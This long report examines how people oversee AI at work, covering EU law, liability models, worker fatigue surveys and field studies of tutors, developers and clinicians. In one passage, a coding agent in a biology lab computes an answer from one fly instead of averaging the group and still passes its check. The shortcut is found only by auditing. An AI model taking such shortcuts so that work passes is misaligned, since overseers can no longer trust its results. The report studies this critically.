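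The Act names automation bias, which is unusual in legislation, but requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. Awareness offers modest protection, since in the trial that Sánchez reviewed, wrong advice impaired the reasoning even of physicians trained in AI.

Article 14 does not limit how many outputs one person may check in an hour, how many systems they may supervise, or how long they may watch without a break. It also does not cover pay, boredom or motivation, or require evidence that overseers catch a certain share of faults. The "support" that Article 26 requires could include enough staff and time, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. General EU working-time law requires a rest break only when the working day exceeds six hours, while most of the decline in detection in laboratory watches occurs within the first half hour.

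Vasquez had most of what Article 14 lists. Uber had trained her for three weeks in the system's limits and in handling emergencies, including people crossing outside crosswalks, and she could take control at any moment. She had no colleague beside her and no supervisor checking whether she was watching. The Act requires a second person only for biometric identification, and it doesn't require a supervisor to make such checks. Her case is only an illustration, since the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

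The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed it, as the National Law Review explains. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Medical devices are in the second group, so a hospital that buys software to draft X-ray reports may have to wait until 2028 for the Act's protection. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

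The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards could still add detail about workload and breaks. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. Legislators considered the stricter duty too burdensome, especially for small firms.

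### Oversight as a reason to approve bad systems

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies ask. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, and officials and vendors can blame the overseer when the algorithm causes harm.

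Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before approval.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is broader than the experimental evidence supports. People repaired or blocked roughly 40% to 60% of the silent defects and excessive actions that researchers put in front of them. Those rates would be useful as one protection among several, but they are far too low to justify a system that would be unacceptable without a person to catch its mistakes. An agency that had never measured its own overseers would not even know their rate. Green's demand for evidence therefore still holds, even if his general claim is too pessimistic.

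Some defenders of oversight reply that catching errors is only one of its uses. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, and making someone answerable for it. EU data protection law already gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene in them.

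Letting people contest decisions also avoids some of the difficulties of watching. An official who hears an appeal looks at one case that somebody has complained about, so nobody has to stay alert for hours. Faults are more common among these cases than among all decisions, and the person appealing, such as a rejected applicant for benefits, may supply facts that the algorithm never had. However, an appeal helps only people who know that something has gone wrong and survive it, so it could not have helped Herzberg.

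Pointing to a responsible person is a weaker reply when that person has no real control. An official who can investigate a case, overrule the algorithm and explain the result can usefully be held responsible, but one who has to approve a case every 20 seconds is in the position that Elish and Doctorow describe. In both cases, Green's objection still applies to an agency that defends a flawed algorithm by promising that somebody will catch its errors.

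### When liability makes users check

Civil liability could give users a reason to check an AI's recommendations, because they would have to pay for harm they failed to prevent. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional who can choose a safe option or follow an AI that recommends a risky one, such as surgery. A mistaken recommendation may harm somebody else. The professional can check the recommendation at a cost, but a check catches only some of the AI's hallucinations, which are confident answers based on false information.

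When professionals are liable, they check only if the AI is moderately reliable. They ignore the recommendations of a poor AI and choose the safe option. If the AI is very good, the expected benefit of a check is too small to justify it. In one illustration, the risky option is worth 4 but is harmful 30% of the time, when it does 20 of harm to the third party and 4 to the professional's reputation. A check reduces the professional's payoff by 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. With these values, the model's formulas imply that a liable professional checks a favourable recommendation only if the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time.

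If the developer is liable instead, the professional in this example never checks. But the developer then has a reason to improve the AI, which it otherwise lacks because buyers cannot see how much it has invested in accuracy. With the same values, making the developer liable produces more total value if the AI is initially right more than about 83% of the time. A liable professional would keep checking up to 95%, so between those two levels, the rule that produces more value also results in less checking.

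A compromise would make users liable unless they had checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. If courts cannot verify what a check revealed, a professional with little reputation at stake may discover that the AI's answer is a hallucination and follow it anyway, because the developer will pay. For less risky decisions, users have more reason to run pointless checks when the checks are bad at exposing errors, since a check that finds nothing frees the user from liability.

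Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, include users who overestimate the AI's accuracy in their model. They find that users without this bias should bear all the liability. Users will then pay less for an AI that exposes them to damages, which gives its manufacturer a reason to make it accurate. De Chiara and colleagues reach the same result when buyers can observe the AI's accuracy.

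In this model, biased users put in too little effort, and manufacturers can profit from their mistake. Moving part of the liability to the manufacturer can then make the AI more accurate and, under some conditions, increase users' effort. Users spend that effort judging what is at stake, such as whether a patient with cancer would benefit from a treatment, rather than checking the AI's prediction. The result is therefore more about careful decisions than about monitoring.

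Both treat effort as a choice, as the models of pay do. The model by De Chiara and colleagues also leaves out people's tendency to miss rare errors, so liable users of a reliable AI may stop checking sooner than the model predicts.

Liability also deters people only if they expect to cause harm or be caught. Uber's operators could lose their jobs for using a phone at the wheel, and nine did in the year before the crash. Vasquez risked dismissal and a criminal charge, but her car had completed the route safely dozens of times, and nobody was watching the recordings.

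## Surveys of fatigue and satisfaction among workers who supervise AI

Investigators of the Tempe crash could only infer whether boredom or trust in the car had led Rafaela Vasquez to look away, but researchers can use surveys to ask workers directly how they feel. Several large surveys have covered AI, though few respondents were employed to watch a system. Most respondents who use AI probably check its output while doing some other job.

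### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and their co-authors were from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the management consultancy that ran the survey, and the University of California, Riverside.

Researchers use the term "brain fry" for a kind of mental exhaustion, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. They asked workers who used AI whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools too much, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". About 14% said yes. These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

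Someone who had one bad afternoon and someone who is exhausted every day would both answer yes to this question. It also covers every use of AI, not only oversight, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue. The 14% is therefore not the share of AI supervisors who find the work tiring.

ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates by occupation of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development, 16% in IT and about 9% among managers. Few marketing workers probably watch a reliable system for rare failures, so their high rate may have more to do with producing a lot of material with several tools.

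In the survey, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. Overseeing AI agents was the most tiring way of using AI. Workers who felt that AI had increased their workload were more likely to report brain fry. Bedard and colleagues suggest that oversight and a growing workload together make people responsible for more results from more tools in the same amount of time. Reported productivity rose with a second tool, rose slightly further with a third and fell with a fourth.

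The direction of these results is more informative than their size. If the percentages compare average ratings, their size depends partly on how the researchers numbered the scale. For example, if average fatigue is 3.0 in one group and 3.36 in the other on a scale from 1 to 5, the difference is 12%. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the averages would be 2.0 and 2.36, and the difference would be 18%.

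News reports differ on the problems associated with brain fry. ITPro writes that sufferers were 39% more likely to want to quit and that a third of them had decision fatigue. Particle.news' *Harvard Study Flags 'AI Brain Fry'* reports 39% more major errors, 11% more minor errors and 33% more decision fatigue. Both 39% figures could be correct, but "a third of sufferers" and "33% more" are different claims. In its own notice of the article, BCG confirms the sample size and says that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit, but gives no percentages.

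These errors are self-reported, and workers can report only the errors they know about. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment seldom knew when they had failed. A worker too tired to check properly might therefore report fewer errors than a careful colleague who finds and corrects them.

### Burnout and mental fatigue

BCG's survey also found that workers who used AI to take over routine or repetitive tasks had lower burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. According to BCG's summary of *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive work and leaves time for creative activities they enjoy.

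Burnout is a lasting condition that develops under chronic stress at work. People feel exhausted, come to dislike their job and become less effective at it. Burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress. Bedard and colleagues use "mental fatigue" to mean an acute condition that occurs when a task requires more attention, working memory and self-control than a person has available. One finance director in the study went back and forth with AI until they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to return to it the next day.

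Mental fatigue and burnout can easily occur separately. A developer who spends the morning checking the work of three coding agents may be unable to think clearly by lunchtime and still like the job. A clerk who copies figures between forms may finish every day with a clear head but dread coming back. If AI takes over the copying and leaves the clerk to check it, the clerk's burnout could fall while mental fatigue stays the same or rises.

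Overseeing AI may tire workers without lowering their morale, because the drudgery AI removes may matter more to them than the checks it adds. But the benefit depends on which tasks AI takes over. A radiologist who likes interpreting scans, for example, would gain little from an AI that did the interpreting.

### Overload, boredom and the direction of cause

BCG surveyed its respondents only once, so it cannot establish that oversight caused their fatigue. Bedard told Axios that the team had noticed the problem among people known as high performers, and the workers most at risk were often enthusiastic early adopters. Such people may take on too much work of every kind, and might be just as tired without AI. Workers who are already overloaded may also turn to AI for help. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as their oversight duties changed, or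 assign the duties at random. BCG is suitably cautious in its summary, writing that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on how to introduce AI and the article recommends that managers redesign work around AI. That is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the survey, but the favourable finding on burnout suggests that the original researchers were not simply looking for harm.

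The survey gives little evidence that supervising AI is boring. Its respondents describe having too much to take in, which is the verification burden in Hallsworth's distinction. An engineering manager quoted in Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* felt mentally "crowded" while double-checking several tools. A radiologist who signs one correct draft after another has too little to take in, and would probably answer no if asked whether the work exceeded his or her mental capacity. Volunteers in laboratory vigilance tasks find the work both monotonous and demanding, so some of the tired workers may also have been bored, but questions about effort and overload cannot show which ones.

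### Checking, explaining and repairing

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, distinguishes checking AI's output from the other chores that come with using it. The survey was conducted in December 2025 and January 2026 and covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. On average, they said that automation by AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours making AI usable, which Hinds and colleagues call "botsitting".

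The table breaks down those 6.4 hours by activity. The last column gives the researchers' "exhaustion multiplier", which is higher for activities more closely linked to feeling worn out by AI.

| Activity | Hours a week | Exhaustion multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Debugging its mistakes | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | 1.1 |

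Supervising output took up about a third of the time and was among the least exhausting parts of the work. Debugging was the most exhausting. BCG, by contrast, found that oversight was the most tiring use of AI, but it asked about overseeing agents, which may have included repairing their work.

Workers also said that 36% of their AI sessions failed outright, forcing them to start again or redo much of the work. Their situation is nearly the opposite of watching for rare failures. Better AI should give them less to debug, which could make the job less exhausting at first and dull later.

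Frequent botsitters were 73% more likely than others to be looking for another job. Hinds and colleagues report results of this kind as odds ratios, which can make a difference look larger than it is. If 30% of the other workers were job-hunting, 73% higher odds would mean that about 43% of the frequent botsitters were, a share roughly 42% larger. It is again unclear whether botsitting makes people want to leave, because people who already want to leave may be more inclined to describe their work as cleaning up after a machine.

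The survey also bears on whether tired supervisors let more faults through. Among workers who felt worn out by AI, 95% admitted to at least one of a set of careless practices, compared with 55% of other workers. Some of these practices clearly involve poor checking. Among all workers surveyed, 41% sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain, and 12% delivered output they believed was wrong. But the set also includes using unapproved tools and blaming AI for one's own mistakes, so someone could check every output carefully and still count among the 95%.

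Botsitting is not always a sign of trouble. Workers who said AI had improved both the speed and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on it, compared with 33% for those who gained least. Some of that time went into checking important results or adding facts the AI had no access to.

Glean, which published the survey, sells AI software for workplaces. The report stresses that AI lacks information about the organisations that use it, and finds that workers are 64% less likely to feel worn out where AI has this information. Supplying it is close to what Glean sells. Several of the researchers work at universities, and they say the main results hold after they adjust for occupation, industry and how heavily people use AI.

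### Losing the enjoyable part of the job

Supervising AI could also make a job worse by replacing work that people liked. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks from their occupations on 33 questions about meaning, freedom, happiness and similar qualities. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. They classed a task as exposed to AI if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on patents.

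Researchers compared 3,179 tasks exposed to AI with 2,349 less exposed ones, all done mainly on a computer. An art director's first page layout, for example, is more exposed than a counsellor's talk with a struggling student. Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to do them. Less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, contact in person, building relationships and social connection. The remaining 26 questions, including whether a task seemed pointless or gave a sense of accomplishment, showed no difference that met the researchers' standard.

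The differences were small, and Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference above 0.1 on a five-point scale as large enough to matter. When they repeated the analysis with only the workers' own ratings, they found the same results for happiness and freedom but not for creativity. GPT-4o's contribution is also hard to assess. Adding its ratings to the workers' raised a measure of agreement by 0.108, but adding them in shuffled order, so that they no longer matched the tasks, still raised it by 0.079.

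Patents also show what inventors have tried to automate, which may differ from what employers hand over. The botsitting survey offers more direct evidence: 51% of workers said AI had already automated meaningful work they would have preferred to keep, with the share rising from 35% among light users to 62% among heavy users. Yet 57% wanted AI to automate more of their job than they expected it to, so workers may resent losing some tasks while being glad to lose others.

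Software engineers who can choose what to delegate seem to keep some of the work they enjoy. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. The other 56% presumably includes both tasks they would have enjoyed and tasks they felt neutral about. One participant said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude for it.

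Staff disagreed about how satisfying the remaining work was. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of the work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. Another said that a day spent prompting Claude was "not very fun or fulfilling" compared with getting absorbed in programming. A third employee had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited instead, having discovered that they enjoyed what the code could do rather than writing it. Monitoring may therefore suit people who care mainly about results better than people who value the craft of programming.

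The engineers also raised Bainbridge's worry about lost skill, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Some staff solved problems without Claude to stay in practice, while others thought they would never need the old skills again.

The respondents work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous, so they may have been reluctant to criticise it. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 who responded. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They were still closely involved in most tasks, which may have protected them from the boredom of watching an AI that rarely needs help.

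### Job satisfaction in larger populations

Surveys of the wider workforce often find that AI users feel better than other workers. In *AI powers into the workplace*, Hayes and Northup report on a 2025 global survey of workers by the payroll company ADP. Among people who used AI every day, 11% were overloaded by stress, compared with 23% of those who never used it. Daily users were also more likely to be fully engaged at work (30% compared with 14%). However, they were four times as likely to say they were less productive than they could be, perhaps because they felt they were doing less of the work themselves.

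These comparisons may reflect who gets to use AI. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a nationally representative Finnish survey from 2023 with 5,742 respondents. It compares AI users with other employees, first directly and then after adjusting for occupation, education, health, remote work and other characteristics. Job satisfaction is rated from 1 to 5, and work engagement combines answers about feeling enthusiastic, happy and energetic at work.

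| | Difference before adjustment | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction, all who use AI at work | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Work engagement, all who use AI at work | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| Work engagement, AI essential to the job | +0.40 | +0.31 |

Most of the advantage in job satisfaction disappeared, and the rest could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of 0.14, so a large average harm from AI use is unlikely. Engagement remained higher, especially among people who said AI was essential to their work, but only 99 respondents said this. Engaged people may also be more likely to seek out AI.

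The average across all AI users could still hide lower satisfaction among those who supervise AI. If one user in ten had a monitoring job and was 0.3 points less satisfied because of it, average satisfaction among users would fall by only 0.03, too little for this survey to detect. Only about 9% of Finnish employees used AI themselves in 2023, and the survey counted speech recognition and machine translation as AI, so few of them can have been supervising anything like today's coding agents. Bryson and colleagues also suggest that Finland's strong social safety net may soften both the benefits and the harms.

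More recent US data are also mostly reassuring. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey of 6,238 employed adults from March 2026, when about half of workers used AI. They counted how many of 11 kinds of task, such as writing or data analysis, each person had used AI for. After adjustment for income, occupation and other factors, people who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives and no more likely to be distressed.

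Workers who used AI more were also somewhat lonelier. The share who felt lonely at least sometimes was 13% higher for each standard deviation of additional AI use. Anthropic's interviews suggest one possible reason: some engineers now took most of their questions to Claude and missed working with colleagues. People can therefore lose contact with colleagues that they enjoyed, even if they find AI useful and don't mind checking its output.

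Studies that find harm often examine relationships with AI other than supervising it. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that greater exposure to AI was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Its definition of exposure included software that allocates work and tracks employees, so many of these people may have been supervised by AI rather than supervising it.

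Research on physicians is closer to the case of the radiologist. *Letter to the editor (March 22, 2026)* (2026), a commentary on working conditions and mental health, cites a study in which doctors who often used AI had 20% higher odds of burnout. It also cites German research that followed workers over time and found no significant harm to their wellbeing and possibly some improvement in their health. Following workers over time makes it easier to rule out that AI users were happier or healthier to begin with.

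Several earlier studies that Bryson and colleagues review found that satisfaction was highest at moderate levels of AI adoption or exposure and lower at high levels. Many relied on reviews that employees chose to post online, or inferred AI use from occupation. The researchers mostly attribute the gains in satisfaction to AI taking over boring and repetitive tasks, much as BCG does for burnout. They attribute the declines at high levels to fear of replacement, outdated skills and overload, rather than to the tedium of checking.

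## Field studies of oversight as a job

Workers who say in surveys that overseeing AI tires them seldom explain which part of the job is tiring. Researchers who follow a group for months can see what people dislike about the work and whether their feelings change when the job changes. Only a few researchers have done this with people who oversee AI, and the groups were small, but sociologists asked similar questions about control-room operators decades ago.

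### Five characteristics of a good job

Work psychologists judge a job by what it asks of people and what it gives them. The SMART model, which Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight assembled from decades of this research, names five characteristics of good work:

- **Stimulating:** the work uses a variety of skills and poses problems to solve.
- **Mastery:** people know what their task is, how it fits into the whole and how well they are doing it.
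- **Autonomous:** they can decide when and how to do it.
- **Relational:** they have contact with others and can see whom their work helps.
- **Tolerable:** the demands are manageable, don't contradict one another and leave room for life outside work.

A job can give a worker some autonomy but little chance to gain mastery. For example, a radiologist might be free to check draft reports in any order but never be told which of the drafts she signed were wrong.

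Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops of three people each to find out what overseers need (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). All 12 participants had marked students' work, half in computer science and half in psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again themselves, which they soon found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

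Participants preferred to concentrate on a few answers where they expected the AI to make more mistakes, such as those with full marks or none. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the others in the group. Another looked for undeserved marks and felt bad about taking them away. Both were checking the same AI, so the purpose they gave the work may have affected how they felt about it.

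In a second session, the groups designed their ideal checking screen on paper. Faas and colleagues identified four requirements from the discussions and designs. Overseers wanted to understand their own role, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with others. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it would tempt them to re-mark everything. One of them also wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with fellow markers. A third group added a penguin that danced when a student had answered well. The researchers warn, however, that overseers who relate to an AI as a colleague may judge it less critically.

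The researchers then combined these requirements with the SMART model to produce twelve points for designers to consider. The participants' wishes closely matched the model, but this is weak evidence for it because the researchers already had it in mind when they interpreted the discussions. The designs were also not built, so nobody knows whether they would help people catch more wrong marks.

### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

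Faas and colleagues (2026) used the same five characteristics to study a real oversight task over three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course taught weekly classes, marked exercises and reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. Over 12 weeks, that minimum comes to 480 conversations, about a fifth of the students' 2,493 interactions with the assistant, if each interaction was one conversation.

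One researcher observed the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The researchers also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires about their work. None of the researchers helped run the course, so tutors could criticise the task more freely.

Tutors complained most about repetition. Six mentioned it in the first workshop and all eight in the second, calling the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They brought it up less and less in their weekly meetings. They read only five conversations a week, so long hours of watching cannot explain their boredom. But one tutor described correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", and others enjoyed learning from the conversations.

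The questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between overseeing the AI and the tutoring job as a whole. But the questions were about whether the work required thought, problem-solving and a variety of skills, and a task can require all of these and still be boring.

Tutors also disliked not knowing whether their comments made any difference. Seven raised this in the first workshop. The comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before exposing students to any changes.

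The tutors also did not agree on how the assistant should behave. One found that commenting felt "like giving an opinion", and noticed that a problem in one conversation could seem like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody responsible for the course has to decide what the assistant should do, and that a better screen cannot settle this. Until somebody decides, nobody can calculate the tutors' detection rate, because there is no agreed definition of a fault.

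The third complaint was a lack of contact with students and with other tutors. In the questionnaires, this was the largest difference between overseeing the AI and the tutoring job as a whole. Several tutors felt their reviews had little effect on students, and one said the task lacked what they saw as the point of tutoring, which was helping students. Some had already been sharing anonymised conversations with one another through private channels.

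Tutors found the workload manageable and were mostly satisfied with their freedom to decide how to do the reviews. When they complained about time, they mainly questioned whether the effort was worthwhile. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". If this is typical, shortening such a task without giving it a clearer purpose might not make it much more satisfying.

### Which changes to the screen helped

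In week 9, the researchers added five features to the reviewing screen and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. The revisions were mainly meant to make it explain less background and reveal less of the answer in its hints.

| Change | What it allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and other criteria | Seven tutors valued being able to pick more interesting ones |
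| Peer sharing | Posting a conversation for other tutors to discuss | Valued, and created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own reviews | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Revised assistant | Seeing the assistant respond to their comments | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |
| Student messaging | Writing to a student about a mistake | Made interventions more direct, but created little contact because students were anonymous and could not reply |
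| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Little needed for managing time, but helped tutors discuss cases with colleagues |

Seven of the eight tutors rated mastery higher in the questionnaire after the changes than in the last one before them, and the eighth gave the same rating. Seven rated contact with others the same or lower, even though tutors had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made tutors notice how little contact the task still offered. The task also became somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because tutors had more coursework of their own near the end of term.

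These results come from eight tutors, seven of them men, who used the new screen for about three weeks. Every tutor received all the changes at once, so the ratings cannot show which change helped, or whether mastery would have risen anyway as tutors gained experience. The study is better evidence of what can go wrong in this kind of job than of how common the problems are. It also did not measure whether tutors noticed more of the assistant's mistakes when they liked the task better.

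### Developers who avoid live watching

The tutors had to review conversations, but software developers can often choose how to supervise an agent. Shipi Dhanorkar and two colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, for example by listing files it must never delete. They agreed on a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They occasionally watched it work, and they reviewed the result afterwards. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. Because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly, the developers could review the result instead of watching.

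This arrangement gives developers variety and control, and spares them long waits for a rare fault. But it moves much of the effort into the final review, which they found difficult because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

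Some developers still read and approved every line, especially when colleagues would rely on them to explain the code. Many also took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

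One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. They may be right, but relying on tests is risky, since the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the automatic check. Checking less can make oversight more bearable for developers, but they and their employers may both fail to notice the defects this lets through.

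### Biologists auditing an agent's work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how researchers in a computational biology laboratory tested coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. To see how the agents worked, the team examined their results, records and failures after the runs and did not watch them continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by auditing the agent's steps. With another fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

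Auditing can take far longer than reading the answer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. To produce an answer of two city names, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The team's lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A graph of the left and right front legs should show them moving alternately, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh use this to illustrate how live monitoring could work, with a few signals that an expert can interpret instead of a complete record of the agent's actions. But the graph can still look plausible when the agent has made a small error. Two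 common programming environments number lists differently, one starting from zero and the other from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

Steering, which means guiding the agent before it starts, is difficult in a different way. The team debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. The agent had to make more decisions when it was given few instructions, and in one small trial it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions made it cost more to run, and the team worried that they gave away the solution. Someone supervising an agent at work is free to give it the solution, but writing it out may take so long that there is little reason to use the agent.

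The biologists' checking seems to have offered much that the tutors lacked. It drew on their expertise, they discussed it as a team, and they could decide among themselves which methods were acceptable. Finding faults was also the purpose of their project, whereas for most supervisors a fault is an interruption. Passi and Singh describe what good checking requires, but they do not report whether the biologists found it satisfying.

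### A year in radiation oncology

Showing how a job changes people over time takes longer than interviews or short projects allow. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a hospital system where an AI had begun to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. A plan has to direct enough radiation at the tumour while protecting healthy tissue. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (specialists who prepare the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they asked staff to think aloud as they worked.

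Early on, planning with the AI was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, but staff gradually explored fewer alternatives. One dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked "good enough". A senior oncologist said his intuition was "rusting". By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand.

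In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists planned a treatment without the AI and took longer than they used to. This fits Bainbridge's warning that skill fades without use, but the exercise was rough and involved very few people. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers found no errors caused by the reduced checking. For routine cases, accepting a good plan sooner may have been sensible. Experienced staff looked more carefully at unusual cases, and one senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy.

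The oncology staff also feared being reduced to "AI babysitters" or "bystanders in their own practice". They still wanted help with what one oncologist called the "grunt work", but not at the cost of their professional instincts. They had started with work they valued and feared losing it, whereas the tutors found their oversight task pointless from early on.

A few participants found ways to maintain their skills and interest. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist organised a weekly contest for colleagues to predict the AI's output, with a free coffee for the winner. When a participant argued for regular manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

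After staff raised concerns, Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing which colleagues had accepted or changed earlier plans, and why. Colleagues' notes could include facts the AI lacked, such as visa restrictions that limited when a foreign patient could receive treatment. Participants said that seeing others overrule the AI made them question their own quick approvals. One physicist called watching the AI make mistakes "a treat", because colleagues' corrections showed that people were still needed. These are participants' impressions, but they are consistent with the tutors' enthusiasm for sharing cases.

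The agreement between these studies would be stronger evidence if separate teams had produced them. Samir Passi worked on the studies of developers, biologists and oncology staff, and Cedric Faas led both the marking workshops and the tutor study. Much of the evidence also comes from people who volunteered to discuss the problems of working with AI.

### Chemical plants and pulp mills

In *Alienation and freedom*, the sociologist Robert Blauner (1964) compared operators who supervised automated chemical plants with printers, textile workers and car workers. He found the operators less alienated than people on car assembly lines.

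*Alienation And Factory Workers*, Dissent's review of the book, lists the four things he meant by alienation: powerlessness, meaninglessness, social isolation and self-estrangement. A self-estranged worker finds nothing of himself in the work and does it only for the pay. In the SMART model, powerlessness roughly corresponds to a lack of autonomy, social isolation to a lack of contact, and self-estrangement to a lack of stimulation. Meaninglessness overlaps with several of the model's characteristics.

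An assembly-line worker repeats one small operation at the speed of the line. By contrast, Blauner's chemical operators looked after a whole stage of production, worked as a crew and could walk around the plant. They could usually set their own pace, and quiet periods alternated with breakdowns they had to fix together. The sociologist Jon Shepard, who compared car workers with people monitoring oil refineries, likewise noted that monitors are responsible for a larger share of production.

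*Alienation And Factory Workers* objects that Blauner came close to treating alienation as the opposite of job satisfaction, even though contented workers may still have little power over their employer. This is a serious problem for a theory of industrial society, but it matters less to whether watching machines is miserable. A bigger problem is the comparison with car assembly lines, because a job can be better than that and still be dull.

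Automation may also not have been the main cause. Blauner wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *blauners version of alienation* (2005), that an industry's technology, division of labour, economic structure and social organisation can each strengthen or counteract alienation. If chemical companies offered secure jobs and good relations with managers, their operators might have been fairly content with many kinds of work.

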